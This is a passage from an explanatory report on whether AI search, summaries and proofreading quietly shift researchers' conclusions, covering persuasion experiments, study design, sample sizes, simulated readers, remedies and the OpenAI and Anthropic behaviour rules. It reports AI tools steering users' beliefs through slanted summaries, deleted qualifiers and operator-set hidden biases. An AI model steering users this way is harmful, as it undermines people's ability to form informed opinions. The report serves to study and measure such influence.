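| 1 (175 people) | No information | 29% | 19% |
| | Told that 80% of suggestions are correct | 20% | 13% |
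| | Told that 20% of suggestions are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment provides the clearest evidence that a warning helps. In the first, people told about the errors did significantly better than people told nothing, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. In the third, warned people followed the AI's bad suggestions almost as often as unwarned people. Once the AI was gone, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used it, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant.

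Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough for people to resist them. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people in each AI group said they had noticed errors. On average, they estimated that about 20% of the suggestions were wrong, close to the true figure of 16.7%. Yet both groups still misdiagnosed about a third of the pictures that the AI got wrong.

The second study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), was a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans that tested whether a warning makes a chatbot less persuasive. Each participant held a belief that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. They discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists'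 view without making up evidence.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly split the participants into four equal groups. One group saw a blank screen, and another read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the political side they opposed. One of these two groups also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party, and read facts suggesting that Altman sympathised with that party.

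On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw the blank screen, 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. Among people who had agreed strongly with the belief, 34.4% of those who saw the blank screen abandoned it altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice did. Even so, most of the chatbot's influence survived.

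### Why did these warnings work?

Vicente and Matute's warnings may have worked because participants could check the AI's suggestions by looking carefully at which colour was more common. In the first experiment, people who knew the AI's error rate did no worse than others on the pictures it got right, so the warning seems to have made them check its suggestions instead of rejecting them all.

The warnings had no detectable effect when participants had no way to check the answer. After the AI was removed, participants also saw five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, warned people diagnosed 59% of these in line with the AI's bias and unwarned people 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An autocomplete suggestion about the death penalty and an AI summary that judges phone bans by their effect on grades are more like these ambiguous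 pictures, because people can reasonably disagree about the death penalty and about how to judge phone bans.

Few people could have checked claims about trade deficits or tax cuts during a short chat, so the chance to check for errors doesn't explain DiGiuseppe and Robison's result. Their participants did, however, face a chatbot that was obviously trying to persuade them, and those who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued with it more. People can't easily argue with an autocomplete that finishes their sentence or a proofreader that deletes one word. An obvious persuader may help people resist, but what they are told about it also matters, because the partisan warnings had more effect than the general notice even though both groups faced the same chatbot.

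Distrust better explains the difference between the notices. The partisan warnings told people that the AI favoured their political opponents, and the stronger one also lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally. Neither helped them tell good arguments from bad ones. The warnings left people more mistaken, by the standard of the economists' consensus, than they would otherwise have been. Vicente and Matute cite a similar result from Gaba and colleagues, who found that warning people about bias made them less likely to trust a fair model.

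A warning that an AI favours phone bans might therefore lead an opponent of bans to dismiss accurate summaries. It might have little effect on a supporter, who is probably more likely to find the summaries reasonable. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test this case, because they never told participants that the AI was biased towards their own party. But Requarth cites a study of 11 AI models in which people often described models that flattered them as "objective" or "fair", even when the models only echoed their views.

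### Does expertise or AI literacy protect people?

One of Requarth's colleagues, an accomplished neuroscientist, asks an AI for feedback on her grant proposals. She isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active" and she doesn't feel bound by its comments. Requarth accepts that experts can spot scientific errors in an AI's suggestions. But he argues that noticing a change in their own framing is a different skill, because the suggestions that caused it may all be correct.

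Experts seem to have some protection against anchoring, though the evidence is mixed. In *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, the anchoring index was 67% for estate agents and 86% for students. Diaz (1997), in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, gave some property appraisers an anonymous expert's earlier valuation of a piece of land. Their estimates differed from those of other appraisers in the direction anchoring predicts, but not significantly. Learning about anchoring may not be enough to prevent it. In *Anchor effects in appraisals* (2020), real estate students still showed the effect after a course that covered it.

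Skill can make a tool's influence more harmful, because skilled people have more accuracy to lose by following it. Requarth cites a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with it. Six people are too few for a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best experts are the safest.

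Strandberg and colleagues found that people with stronger analytical skills corrected more of their altered answers, but people more involved in politics did not. General reasoning ability may therefore help people notice changes more than interest in the subject does.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how researchers edit abstracts, suggests that experience with academic writing helps people identify the quirks of AI-written text. But recognising AI text doesn't necessarily lead to deeper editing. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), when people with at least a master's degree knew that an abstract was AI-written, they restructured it 16.1% less and replaced words 18.8% more. Replacing words may not fix an abstract that emphasises the wrong things.

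Familiarity with AI seems to offer even less protection. Understanding how language models work doesn't tell anyone what a particular summary has left out. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* found no significant difference between how frequent AI users and other people edited AI text. Requarth also cites an experiment in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law-school admission test. Those who knew more about AI judged their own performance more confidently but less accurately. This is only indirect evidence, because the participants were judging their test performance, not whether the AI had changed their opinions.

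When Requarth wrote in May 2026, nobody had followed scientists to look for undetected shifts in their thinking. But he argues that any group claiming to be an exception should have to prove it.

That is reasonable if the claim is that experts are immune. But much of the evidence about experts comes from unfamiliar cases, such as a house they have just toured or a stranger's mammogram. A scientist who has studied phone bans for years knows much more that she can weigh against an AI's summary. That knowledge might make her harder to persuade, as prior knowledge seems to have done for the Indian voters in the search experiments, but it might not make her any better at noticing when her views shift.

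## How could hidden influence be measured?

An experimenter can measure how much an AI influences researchers' conclusions by giving similar researchers different help with the same question and comparing what they conclude. Asking the researchers won't reveal this influence if people can't reliably report what changed their minds. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on search, summaries and proofreading together, but most of the methods it needs already exist.

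### One study from start to finish

Suppose an experimenter recruits researchers who are used to reading evidence but haven't worked on phone bans. After reading a one-page introduction, each participant gives a provisional answer to the question "Should schools ban phones?" on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely).

The experimenter then randomly splits the participants into two groups, or arms. In the AI arm, an AI finds ten papers, summarises them and proofreads the participant's report. In the other arm, a librarian, a human summariser and a copy editor do the same jobs. Participants in both arms write their own reports, reread the corrected versions and answer the question again.

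The effect of the AI help is the difference between the arms' average final answers. If the AI arm averages 56 and the other arm averages 52, the effect is 4 points.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, set out the logic of this kind of comparison. Each participant has two possible final answers: Y(1), with AI help, and Y(0), without it. The AI's influence on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but each person can do the task for the first time only once, so we see only one of the two answers. If participants are randomly assigned to work with or without AI help, the difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the average influence, but not the influence on any one person.

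According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), researchers treat a change within people or a difference between groups as strong evidence that an AI was persuasive. Here, comparing each person's first answer with their last would not isolate the AI's influence, because researchers who read ten papers ought to change their minds anyway. If both arms started at 45, the AI arm moved by 11 points, but 7 of those points would probably have come with human help too.

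The provisional answer is still useful because it makes the comparison between arms more precise. But asking for it could change the result, since someone who has committed to an answer may stick to it. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of trade-off. Questions asked before a treatment can change how people respond to it, while the treatment can influence the answers to questions asked afterwards. An experimenter could ask for the provisional answer weeks earlier, as in the second co-writing experiment on the death penalty and fracking, or skip it for a random half of the participants and check whether the effect is different for them.

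### Separating search, summaries and proofreading

With only two arms, the experimenter couldn't tell which kind of help moved people. The solution is to randomise each kind separately, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The table shows invented average final answers for each one:

| Search | Summaries | Human copy editor | AI proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | Human | 50 | 51 |
| Librarian | AI | 52 | 53 |
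| AI | Human | 54 | 55 |
| AI | AI | 58 | 59 |

To find the effect of AI search, we compare the four groups that had it with the four that did not:

(54 + 55 + 58 + 59) / 4 − (50 + 51 + 52 + 53) / 4 = 56.5 − 51.5 = 5 points

The same calculation gives 3 points for AI summaries and 1 point for AI proofreading. Every participant counts towards all three results, so the experiment needs no more people than a study of search alone.

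The table also shows whether one kind of help strengthens another. AI summaries add 2 points when a librarian chose the papers and 4 points when an AI did. This might happen if the AI found more papers that favour a ban and then summarised them favourably too. Such combined effects are hard to detect because an estimate of the difference between two effects is twice as uncertain as an estimate of one effect. Detecting a combined effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size.

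The three kinds of help also happen in sequence, so the experimenter could ask for a conclusion after each step. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), a study of search results and AI-generated podcasts, measured attitudes before, between and after the two, so it could report the change in attitude after each. But asking more often gives people more chances to commit to a conclusion, and random assignment already separates the effects.

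### What should the AI be compared with?

There is no neutral summary to use as a baseline, because a summariser has to choose what to leave out and another careful summariser would choose differently. In the history experiment, GPT-4o's default accounts moved readers by d = 0.14 compared with Wikipedia, but either text could have been the slanted one.

One solution is to compare two tools instructed to lean in opposite directions. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, readers of the liberal and conservative accounts ended up 0.31 points apart, which shows that framing moved people, whether or not Wikipedia is neutral. However, the comparison doesn't show how far an ordinary tool moves them.

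An experimenter can compare an ordinary AI with the human help it would replace. This shows what changes when a researcher switches from one to the other. If the researchers who used the AI end up 4 points more favourable to phone bans, the AI may be slanted, or the human summarisers may have been too critical. The experimenter should use several human summarisers, so that one person's opinions don't decide the result, and give the AI and the summarisers the same papers and word limit.

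The influence of proofreading is easier to measure, because the writer's own draft shows what she meant to say. An experiment could give some participants their draft back with only the spelling corrected, and give others a full AI proofread. If the second group ends up with different opinions from the first, the wording changes are the likely cause.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to tell participants who or what helped them. Hiding the source isolates the effect of the text. But ordinary users know when they are using an AI, and may trust it more or less than a librarian. Randomly labelling each summary as AI-written or human-written would separate the effect of the text from the effect of believing an AI wrote it.

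### When an average of zero hides influence

An AI could change almost everyone's conclusion without changing the average. Suppose half the participants would have ended at 30 and half at 70, but the AI's cautious, balanced summaries pull everyone a fifth of the way towards 50. The two halves end at 34 and 66. The average is still 50, so the experiment would show no effect.

The opinion model by Tsirtsis and colleagues gives the general rule. If the AI pulls opinions towards a neutral point ν, and m is the weight that remains on a person's own opinion, the average shift is

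(1 − m)(ν − average starting opinion)

In the example, m is 0.8 and ν and the average are both 50, so the shift is 0.2 × 0 = 0. An AI that favours the middle could therefore look harmless in any evenly divided group.

The experimenter can detect this by also measuring spread. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 20 to 16. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a related measure, stance extremity. After a group discussion, people who had used the AI differed from a control group by 0.01 points on this measure (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.14), so the AI doesn't seem to have moved people noticeably towards the middle or the extremes.

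Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), people answered the same question after each of several searches. The average change after the second and third searches was close to zero, but individual changes varied widely. Some people became firmer in their views and others became less firm.

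Sorting people by how their attitudes changed doesn't necessarily reveal hidden influence. *Search or Chat?* (2026) classifies each person's attitude as unchanged, strengthened, weakened or flipped. These categories would reveal a pull towards the middle, because many attitudes would weaken. But "strengthened" covers both a supporter of school uniforms who becomes more supportive and an opponent who becomes more opposed, so the categories alone might not show that a tool favours one side.

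Researchers have to compare the spread of answers between arms, because before-and-after comparisons are misleading here too. An extreme first answer is often partly due to chance, such as a misread question, so people who give one tend to give a milder second answer even if nothing has influenced them.

Conclusions could also vary less in the AI arm even if the AI doesn't pull people towards the middle. Ten human summarisers may lean in ten different ways, which would scatter their readers' conclusions, while one AI gives everybody much the same account. Plotting final answers against provisional ones would help to separate the two explanations. If the AI does pull people towards the middle, their final answers should depend less on their provisional ones.

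### Do participants know how far they moved?

The obvious method is to ask users whether the AI changed their conclusion, and studies still use similar questions. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), people learned about behaviours such as recycling from a chatbot, an essay or a game, then said whether the issue had become more or less important to them. In the chatbot group, 79% said it had become more important, compared with 29% in the essay group and 14% in the game group.

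Graham and Coppock found that people can be badly wrong about whether a piece of information changed their views. In one experiment, people read about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked whether the accusation made them less likely to support him, 87% of Democrats said yes, while most Republicans said it made no difference. The researchers randomly assigned other people to read the same text with or without the accusation, then asked how likely they were to support him. On a seven-point scale, the accusation changed Democrats' support by 0.02 points and lowered Republicans' by 2.01.

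The Democrats had hardly supported Cornish to begin with, so they had little support to lose. They were probably using the question to say they disliked him. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution, where people report their opinion instead of how it changed. In the phone-ban study, a participant might say the AI's summaries influenced her simply because she agrees with them.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking for two opinions instead. People first give their current opinion, then say what it would have been if they hadn't known the information. For Cornish, this gave average changes of −0.49 among Democrats and −1.07 among Republicans, which were still inaccurate but much closer. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* reports that, across 20 comparisons with randomised results, the usual question gave the wrong direction 12 times and the two-opinion version 3 times. Some mistakes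 may be due to chance, because many groups were small.

In the phone-ban study, participants in the AI arm would give their final answer and then estimate what they would have said with a librarian, a human summariser and a copy editor instead. Suppose their final answers average 56 and their estimates average 55. On average, they believe the AI moved them by 1 point, but the comparison between arms shows that it moved them by 4, so they are unaware of three-quarters of the shift.

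This is harder than imagining never having heard of an accusation, because participants don't know what the librarian would have found. They may just repeat their provisional answer. The method also measures awareness only for the whole group, since nobody knows how much the AI changed any one person's answer.

### Why not study only the people who deny any influence?

Comparing the participants in the AI arm who say the AI had no effect on them with the other arm can produce a difference even when there is no hidden influence.

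Suppose each arm has 100 supporters of phone bans, who all answer 70, and 100 opponents, who all answer 30. The AI favours bans but changes nobody's mind. Opponents notice its slant more often and suspect that it affected them, so only 60 of them deny any influence, compared with 90 supporters. The average answer among the people who deny it is

(90 × 70 + 60 × 30) / 150 = 54

The other arm averages 50. The experimenter would report a hidden effect of 4 points, although the AI had no effect. With other numbers, the same mistake could conceal a real effect.

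Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against selecting participants based on anything the treatment could have affected. Their warning applies to dropping participants who never opened the AI's summaries. Those participants may have been the most sceptical, and the experimenter can't identify similar participants to drop from the other arm.

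Errors in measuring awareness can also create false evidence of unconscious influence, as *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) shows with a simulation. The paper simulated 200 participants in an experiment on barely visible images. For each participant, a single internal signal determined both how much an image sped up their reactions and how well they scored on a test of whether they had seen it, with separate random errors added to each. Without that signal, an image would have had no effect on average. Even so, the participants whose scores classed them as unaware reacted 10.9 milliseconds faster on average (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 15.9).

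When a study tests whether people saw an image, some who did see it score badly by chance. Similarly, a participant who half suspects that the AI influenced them might still tick "no influence". Shanks recommends using one measure to select people who seem unaware and a second, independent measure to check that they are.

Others think better statistics can solve the problem. In *Avoiding pitfalls*, Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021) propose classing people as unaware only if there is positive evidence that they are. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* continues the dispute by replying to researchers who rejected Shanks's argument. The phone-ban study can avoid the issue by keeping everyone in their original group and comparing the average estimated shift with the average real one.

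### How many people would it take?

By convention, experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of finding one if it doesn't (5% significance). With n people in each arm, the difference between the averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2/n) standard deviations. To meet both targets, the true effect has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as that error:

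d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n ≈ 15.7 / d²

For the effect of the default accounts in the history experiment, this gives 15.7 / 0.14² ≈ 800 people per arm.

The provisional answers can reduce this number. If they have a correlation of r with the final answers, the experimenter can remove the differences that existed beforehand, which multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, that is 0.51:

| Effect (d) | People per arm | With a provisional answer (r = 0.7) |
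|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 130 |
| 0.14 | 800 | 410 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 3,200 |

A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Participants who know little about phone bans at the start could change their minds a lot after reading ten papers, with or without AI. If the correlation were only 0.4, each arm would need about 670 people to detect an effect of 0.14.

We can convert these effects to points using the spread of opinions in a real experiment. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had about 500 people in each of three arms, and their initial attitudes had a standard deviation of about 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. With that spread, d = 0.14 is 3.5 points and d = 0.05 is just over 1 point. An analysis that doesn't use initial attitudes can detect a difference of about 4.4 points with 500 people per arm.

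The effect is harder to detect if participants in the non-AI arm use AI anyway. In the ICML experiment, 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using LLMs said they had used one. If the same share of the non-AI arm used AI here and it affected them just as much, the measured effect would shrink from 0.14 to about 0.11. Each arm would then need about 1,300 people instead of 800.

With the eight-group design, 800 people per arm means 1,600 in total, since half of them get AI help with each task. Recruiting that many researchers for a day's work would be expensive, but possible for a large conference or publisher. Most teams probably couldn't recruit enough people to detect an effect of 0.05. If a study of 200 researchers found no effect, that would be only weak evidence against an influence as large as the one in the history experiment.

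### Measuring the lean of a text

The experimenter also needs to know which way the AI leans. If it favours phone bans but opposes school uniforms, its effects on the two topics could cancel out in the overall average. Auditing the AI's texts before the experiment makes it possible to predict a direction for each topic and preregister it. Four kinds of instrument are available:

| Instrument | How it works | How it can fail |
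|---|---|---|
| Stance classifier | Uses labelled examples to score a text from "against" to "for" | Struggles with neutral or sarcastic text, and may treat confident wording as a stronger stance |
| Embeddings | Turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how far an edit moves it | Mix style with argument, and the distance doesn't show which side gained |
| LLM judge | Another AI model reads the text and rates its stance | Depends on its instructions and examples, and may share the lean of the tool it is judging |
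| Blinded human raters | People rate texts without knowing which ones an AI wrote or edited | Are slow and expensive, often disagree, and may recognise AI wording |

A classifier's overall accuracy can hide large differences between topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues' classifiers were correct about 93% of the time on cloning but only 82% on feminism. They also had to label every statement "for" or "against", which made them unusable when the researchers tried them on Grok's explanations of posts about abortion, because many of the statements were neutral.

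They switched to GPT-5.4 as a judge and gave it 15 labelled examples. One example labelled as favouring abortion is just the claim that giving birth carries a risk of death about 14 times higher than having an abortion. This label makes sense for detecting framing, since a writer can support one side by choosing which facts to mention. But a judge given these examples might class an accurate summary of one-sided evidence as slanted. One of the five statements against abortion also appears twice, which is slightly careless.

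Human raters are the best check on the other instruments, but their opinions can bias their ratings. Someone who supports phone bans may see a summary that favours them as neutral. Recruiting raters from both sides and showing them the source and the summary together helps. For edited drafts, raters can see the original and edited versions in random order and say which is more favourable or more certain.

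An auditor can test any of these methods on changes she has made herself. She could take 150 conclusions, remove "perhaps" from 50, reverse the argument in 50 and leave the rest alone. A method that misses many of the deleted qualifiers can't show that a proofreader is harmless. If a method reports changes in the untouched texts, it would also report them in edits that preserve the meaning.

### Can simulated readers replace people?

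An LLM can simulate 1,600 readers in an afternoon, which could avoid the expense of recruiting 1,600 researchers. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues tested how well LLMs simulate changes in people's opinions in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026). They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then simulated each person, using that person's initial opinions, demographic details and personality scores.

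Five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction, but even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5 Mini's predictions were off by an average of 0.82 points, but errors in opposite directions almost cancelled out, leaving an average difference of 0.01.

The simulated readers also changed their opinions more often than people, who often kept their original view, but the changes were smaller. Most of the models gave too many neutral answers. An experimenter who used them to test whether AI summaries pull people towards the middle might therefore find a pull that came from the simulation itself. The models also couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing, as their rankings were almost unrelated to the human ones.

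When the models also had to guess people's initial opinions, all six failed to reproduce the final ones. An experimenter would therefore still have to survey real people about their initial opinions, and could skip only the second half of the study.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how well simulations estimate the difference between an experiment's groups, which is what an experimenter most wants from them. They used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regression formulas fitted to survey data, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with just over 4 for the formulas.

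The errors were largest for what people did and smaller for what they believed, so they might also be smaller in a study of conclusions. Still, an average error of 9 points is far too large to detect an effect of 3.5 points. Showing the models examples from similar people made their individual answers more accurate but made their estimates of the effects worse in eight of nine comparisons.

Newer models may simulate readers better, though Pohl and colleagues found that a more capable model was not always a better simulator. For now, simulated readers could help an experimenter find confusing questions before the study begins, but they can't show whether AI summaries change people's conclusions. Zyskind also used AI readers to test how researchers would react to exaggerated accounts of earlier work, so those results call for the same caution.

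### A check that one person can run

A researcher can run a small version of the experiment on herself. Proofreading is the easiest use to check, because she can compare her text before and after and list every change to a qualifier, a number or a conclusion. A colleague who doesn't know which version is hers can also judge which sounds more certain. Neither check measures whether the AI changed her beliefs.

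To test summaries, she needs about 20 questions on which she has some opinion but hasn't read the research, and a colleague to help:

1. For each question, she writes down her provisional answer from 0 to 100 before using any AI.
2. Her colleague chooses a few papers on each question, has an AI summarise them and notes which side the summaries favour, without telling her.
3. She flips a coin for each question. If it lands heads, she reads the AI's summaries. If it lands tails, she reads the papers' own abstracts and conclusions.
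4. She answers the question again.
5. Her colleague calculates how far each answer moved towards the side that the AI's summaries favoured, then compares the averages for heads and tails.

The tails questions show how far she would have moved in that direction anyway. Without them, she couldn't tell the AI's influence from the effect of learning about the subject.

Twenty questions are too few to detect anything but a very large influence. With ten heads and ten tails, the sample-size formula gives a minimum detectable effect of √(15.7 / 10) ≈ 1.25 standard deviations. If her shifts typically vary by 15 points, the AI would have to move her by about 19 points per question for her to have an 80% chance of noticing. Detecting an effect as small as the one in the history experiment would take her 800 questions of each kind, or about 30 years at one question a week.

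She would also know she was testing herself, and might read the AI's summaries more critically than usual. If she found no difference, she could conclude only that the AI probably doesn't change her mind dramatically while she is watching for it.

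## What can users, developers and publishers do about it?

Researchers have tested some remedies on people and others only on texts, and much sensible advice has not been tested directly. The distinction matters because a remedy that makes summaries more faithful may not change what readers conclude.

### What users can do

The table lists five habits that could help the phone-ban researcher. The times are rough guesses for someone with ten papers and a 3,000-word draft.

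| Habit | Entry point | Evidence | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the opposing case | Literature search | Similar methods worked on people | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Writing down a conclusion before reading the AI's | Summaries | Only plausible; related experiments on people are mixed | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Reading key sources in full | Summaries | Only plausible | An hour or more per paper |
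| Asking for a list of corrections, not a new text | Proofreading | A similar method worked on texts | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Reviewing tracked changes | Proofreading | Only plausible | 10 minutes for a light edit, much longer for a heavy one |

She could search for the opposing case by asking for studies in which phone bans helped, then separately for studies in which they made no difference or did harm. Showing people both sides has worked in experiments. Alternating the results removed the effect of search rankings on voters, and a broader chatbot answer changed people's beliefs about ageing. Simply searching twice did not help in the small study that tested it, perhaps because a second search can be as one-sided as the first. A list with equal numbers of studies from each side would also mislead her if 20 good studies pointed one way and two weak ones pointed the other.

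Writing down her conclusion first lets her see whether it later changes, though it doesn't stop an AI from influencing it, as the pathology experiment showed. If she goes from 60 out of 100 to 75, she can look for the study that persuaded her and read it properly. Her memory would be less reliable than a written record, as the busing experiment showed. She should also note which outcomes she cares about, such as grades, bullying and sleep, in case the summaries cover only one of them. The main drawback is that committing to an answer could make her slower to accept good evidence against it.

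Reading all ten papers in full would take up most of the time the summaries saved her. She could instead read the two or three that would change her conclusion if they were wrong, ideally before reading the AI's summaries of them. No experiment seems to have tested whether reading the source afterwards undoes the effect of a slanted summary.

For proofreading, users could ask the AI to list each error with its correction instead of returning a corrected text. They would then type in the corrections they accept, so they would make every change themselves. Nobody appears to have compared such lists with rewritten texts, but in *CrisisFake*, AI given strict instructions to correct only errors left more than half of the posts unchanged.

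If she does accept a new version, her word processor can compare it with her draft and mark every difference. This is safer than asking the AI what it changed, because its answer may be incomplete. At ten seconds per change, checking 60 changes takes 10 minutes, but checking 600 takes 100 minutes, and few people would stay attentive for that long. She could start with changes to qualifiers, numbers, words such as "not", and the sentences that state her conclusions.

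### Can a different way of summarising help?

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies on AI output, three for fact-checking and 15 for summaries. Five of the summary remedies only change the prompt, for example by telling the model to stay neutral or to criticise and rewrite its own draft. Two summarise the text in parts, and two rearrange it before the model summarises it. The other six change how the model picks each word, which users of an ordinary chatbot can't do.

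The researchers tried all fifteen on three small models, with 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. The table shows how often the summary of a review had a different tone from the review itself, for some of the remedies:

| Remedy | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.5% | 34.5% |
| Instruction to stay neutral and cover everything | 24.0% | 15.2% | 25.5% |
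| Draft, self-criticism and rewrite | 23.0% | 15.2% | 22.8% |
| Equal segments | 20.7% | 15.1% | 22.6% |
| Making negative words less likely | 18.9% | 13.6% | 25.0% |
| Shuffling the sentences | 26.6% | 21.2% | 28.2% |

All fifteen remedies reduced changes of tone in Phi-3-mini's summaries of reviews but increased them in Llama 3.2 3B's. Phi-3-mini's summaries had far more errors to begin with. On news interviews, only the instruction to stay neutral helped all three models, each by about one percentage point (from 22.1% to 20.9%, for example). Users therefore can't assume that a sensible-sounding instruction will work. Asking for accuracy also backfired in the study of overgeneralised summaries.

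The best result for Llama 3 8B on reviews came from making negative words less likely. The improvement was nine summaries in 1,000, which could be chance. The method may also add slant by making criticism sound milder than it was in the reviews.

The remedies did even less to stop summaries from favouring the opening of a text. Only one of the 90 results (15 remedies, each tried with three models and two kinds of text) was better than using no remedy. In that case, Mirostat, which keeps adjusting how random the model's word choices are, reduced the share of Phi-3-mini's review summaries that favoured the opening from 5.4% to 4.2%.

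When the researchers shuffled the sentences, the share of Llama 3 8B's review summaries that favoured the opening rose from 7.0% to 11.5%, even though shuffling should have removed any advantage of coming first. If they scored these summaries against the original order, as their definition implies, part of the score is probably due to openings that state the main point.

Equal segments did most to bring summaries closer to the text as a whole. The method works like this:

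1. Choose a length for the whole summary, such as 300 words.
2. Cut the document into three equal parts: beginning, middle and end.
3. Ask the AI to summarise each part separately in about 100 words, without showing it the others.
4. Put the three summaries together in order.

The head teacher's closing remark that it is too early to judge would then get as much space as the praise at the start of the interview.

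With this method, the average similarity between Llama 3 8B's summaries and the three parts of a review rose from 0.843 to 0.910. But the share of summaries that favoured the opening also rose, from 7.0% to 15.1%. Both can happen because similarity to every part increased, while the average gap between the opening and the middle hardly changed (0.018 to 0.021). Longer summaries could also raise similarity to every part, so better coverage may not explain the whole gain.

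Anyone can split a document into three equal segments and ask an ordinary chatbot to summarize each one. This takes two extra requests per document. In a research paper, though, a limitation near the end may qualify a result near the beginning, and the AI would never process the two together. Equal lengths also give a long list of methods as much space as the findings. Asking the AI to merge the three summaries would make the result read better, but would also give it another chance to drop a qualifier.

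Nobody tested these remedies on readers, and the models were small and are now old. Recent models gave more encouraging results with full documents plus careful instructions, and with a separate checking step.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October edition (OpenAI, 2025), a model asked to translate, annotate or reformat a text "should not change any aspects of the text" beyond the request. In a chat, the model may point out other problems separately. In one of the spec's examples, a programmer asks for a small formal addition to code that contains a bug. The model should make the addition, leave the bug alone and mention it afterwards. A proofreader following the same rule would correct the phone-ban researcher's "seem", leave her "perhaps" in place and raise any doubts about the claim in a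 separate note.

The same edition barred models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". The quoted words describe a slanted summary well, but an unintended default lean is not obviously an agenda. A separate rule on objectivity fits better, because under it models should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

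Other companies that build products on OpenAI's models could override the objectivity rule. In one of the Spec's examples, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know this. OpenAI set a stricter rule for ChatGPT itself, where third parties should not be able to introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Someone using another company's writing assistant therefore had less protection than a ChatGPT user from biases written into the model's instructions.

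On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz compared the old and new editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

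In the January 2026 edition of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its Claude models to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company calls the *Constitution* the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave.

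OpenAI's editing rule is easier to check than Anthropic's principle, because anyone can compare a draft with the edited version and look for changes the writer didn't request. Anthropic's principle covers more kinds of influence, including what a model includes in a summary, but it works best against deliberate steering, because a model can't disclose a bias it can't detect.

Neither company appears to have published results showing whether its models follow these rules when they summarise or edit. In February 2025, OpenAI released prompts it uses to test how well its models follow the Spec. It also acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new edition, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

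The grammar edits that changed student essays suggest that the editing rule needs testing, although the expert's comments complicated that experiment. For a cleaner test, a company could give its model 1,000 drafts full of words such as "perhaps" and "some", ask it to correct only the spelling, and count how many of those words remain.

### Which AI edits must researchers disclose?

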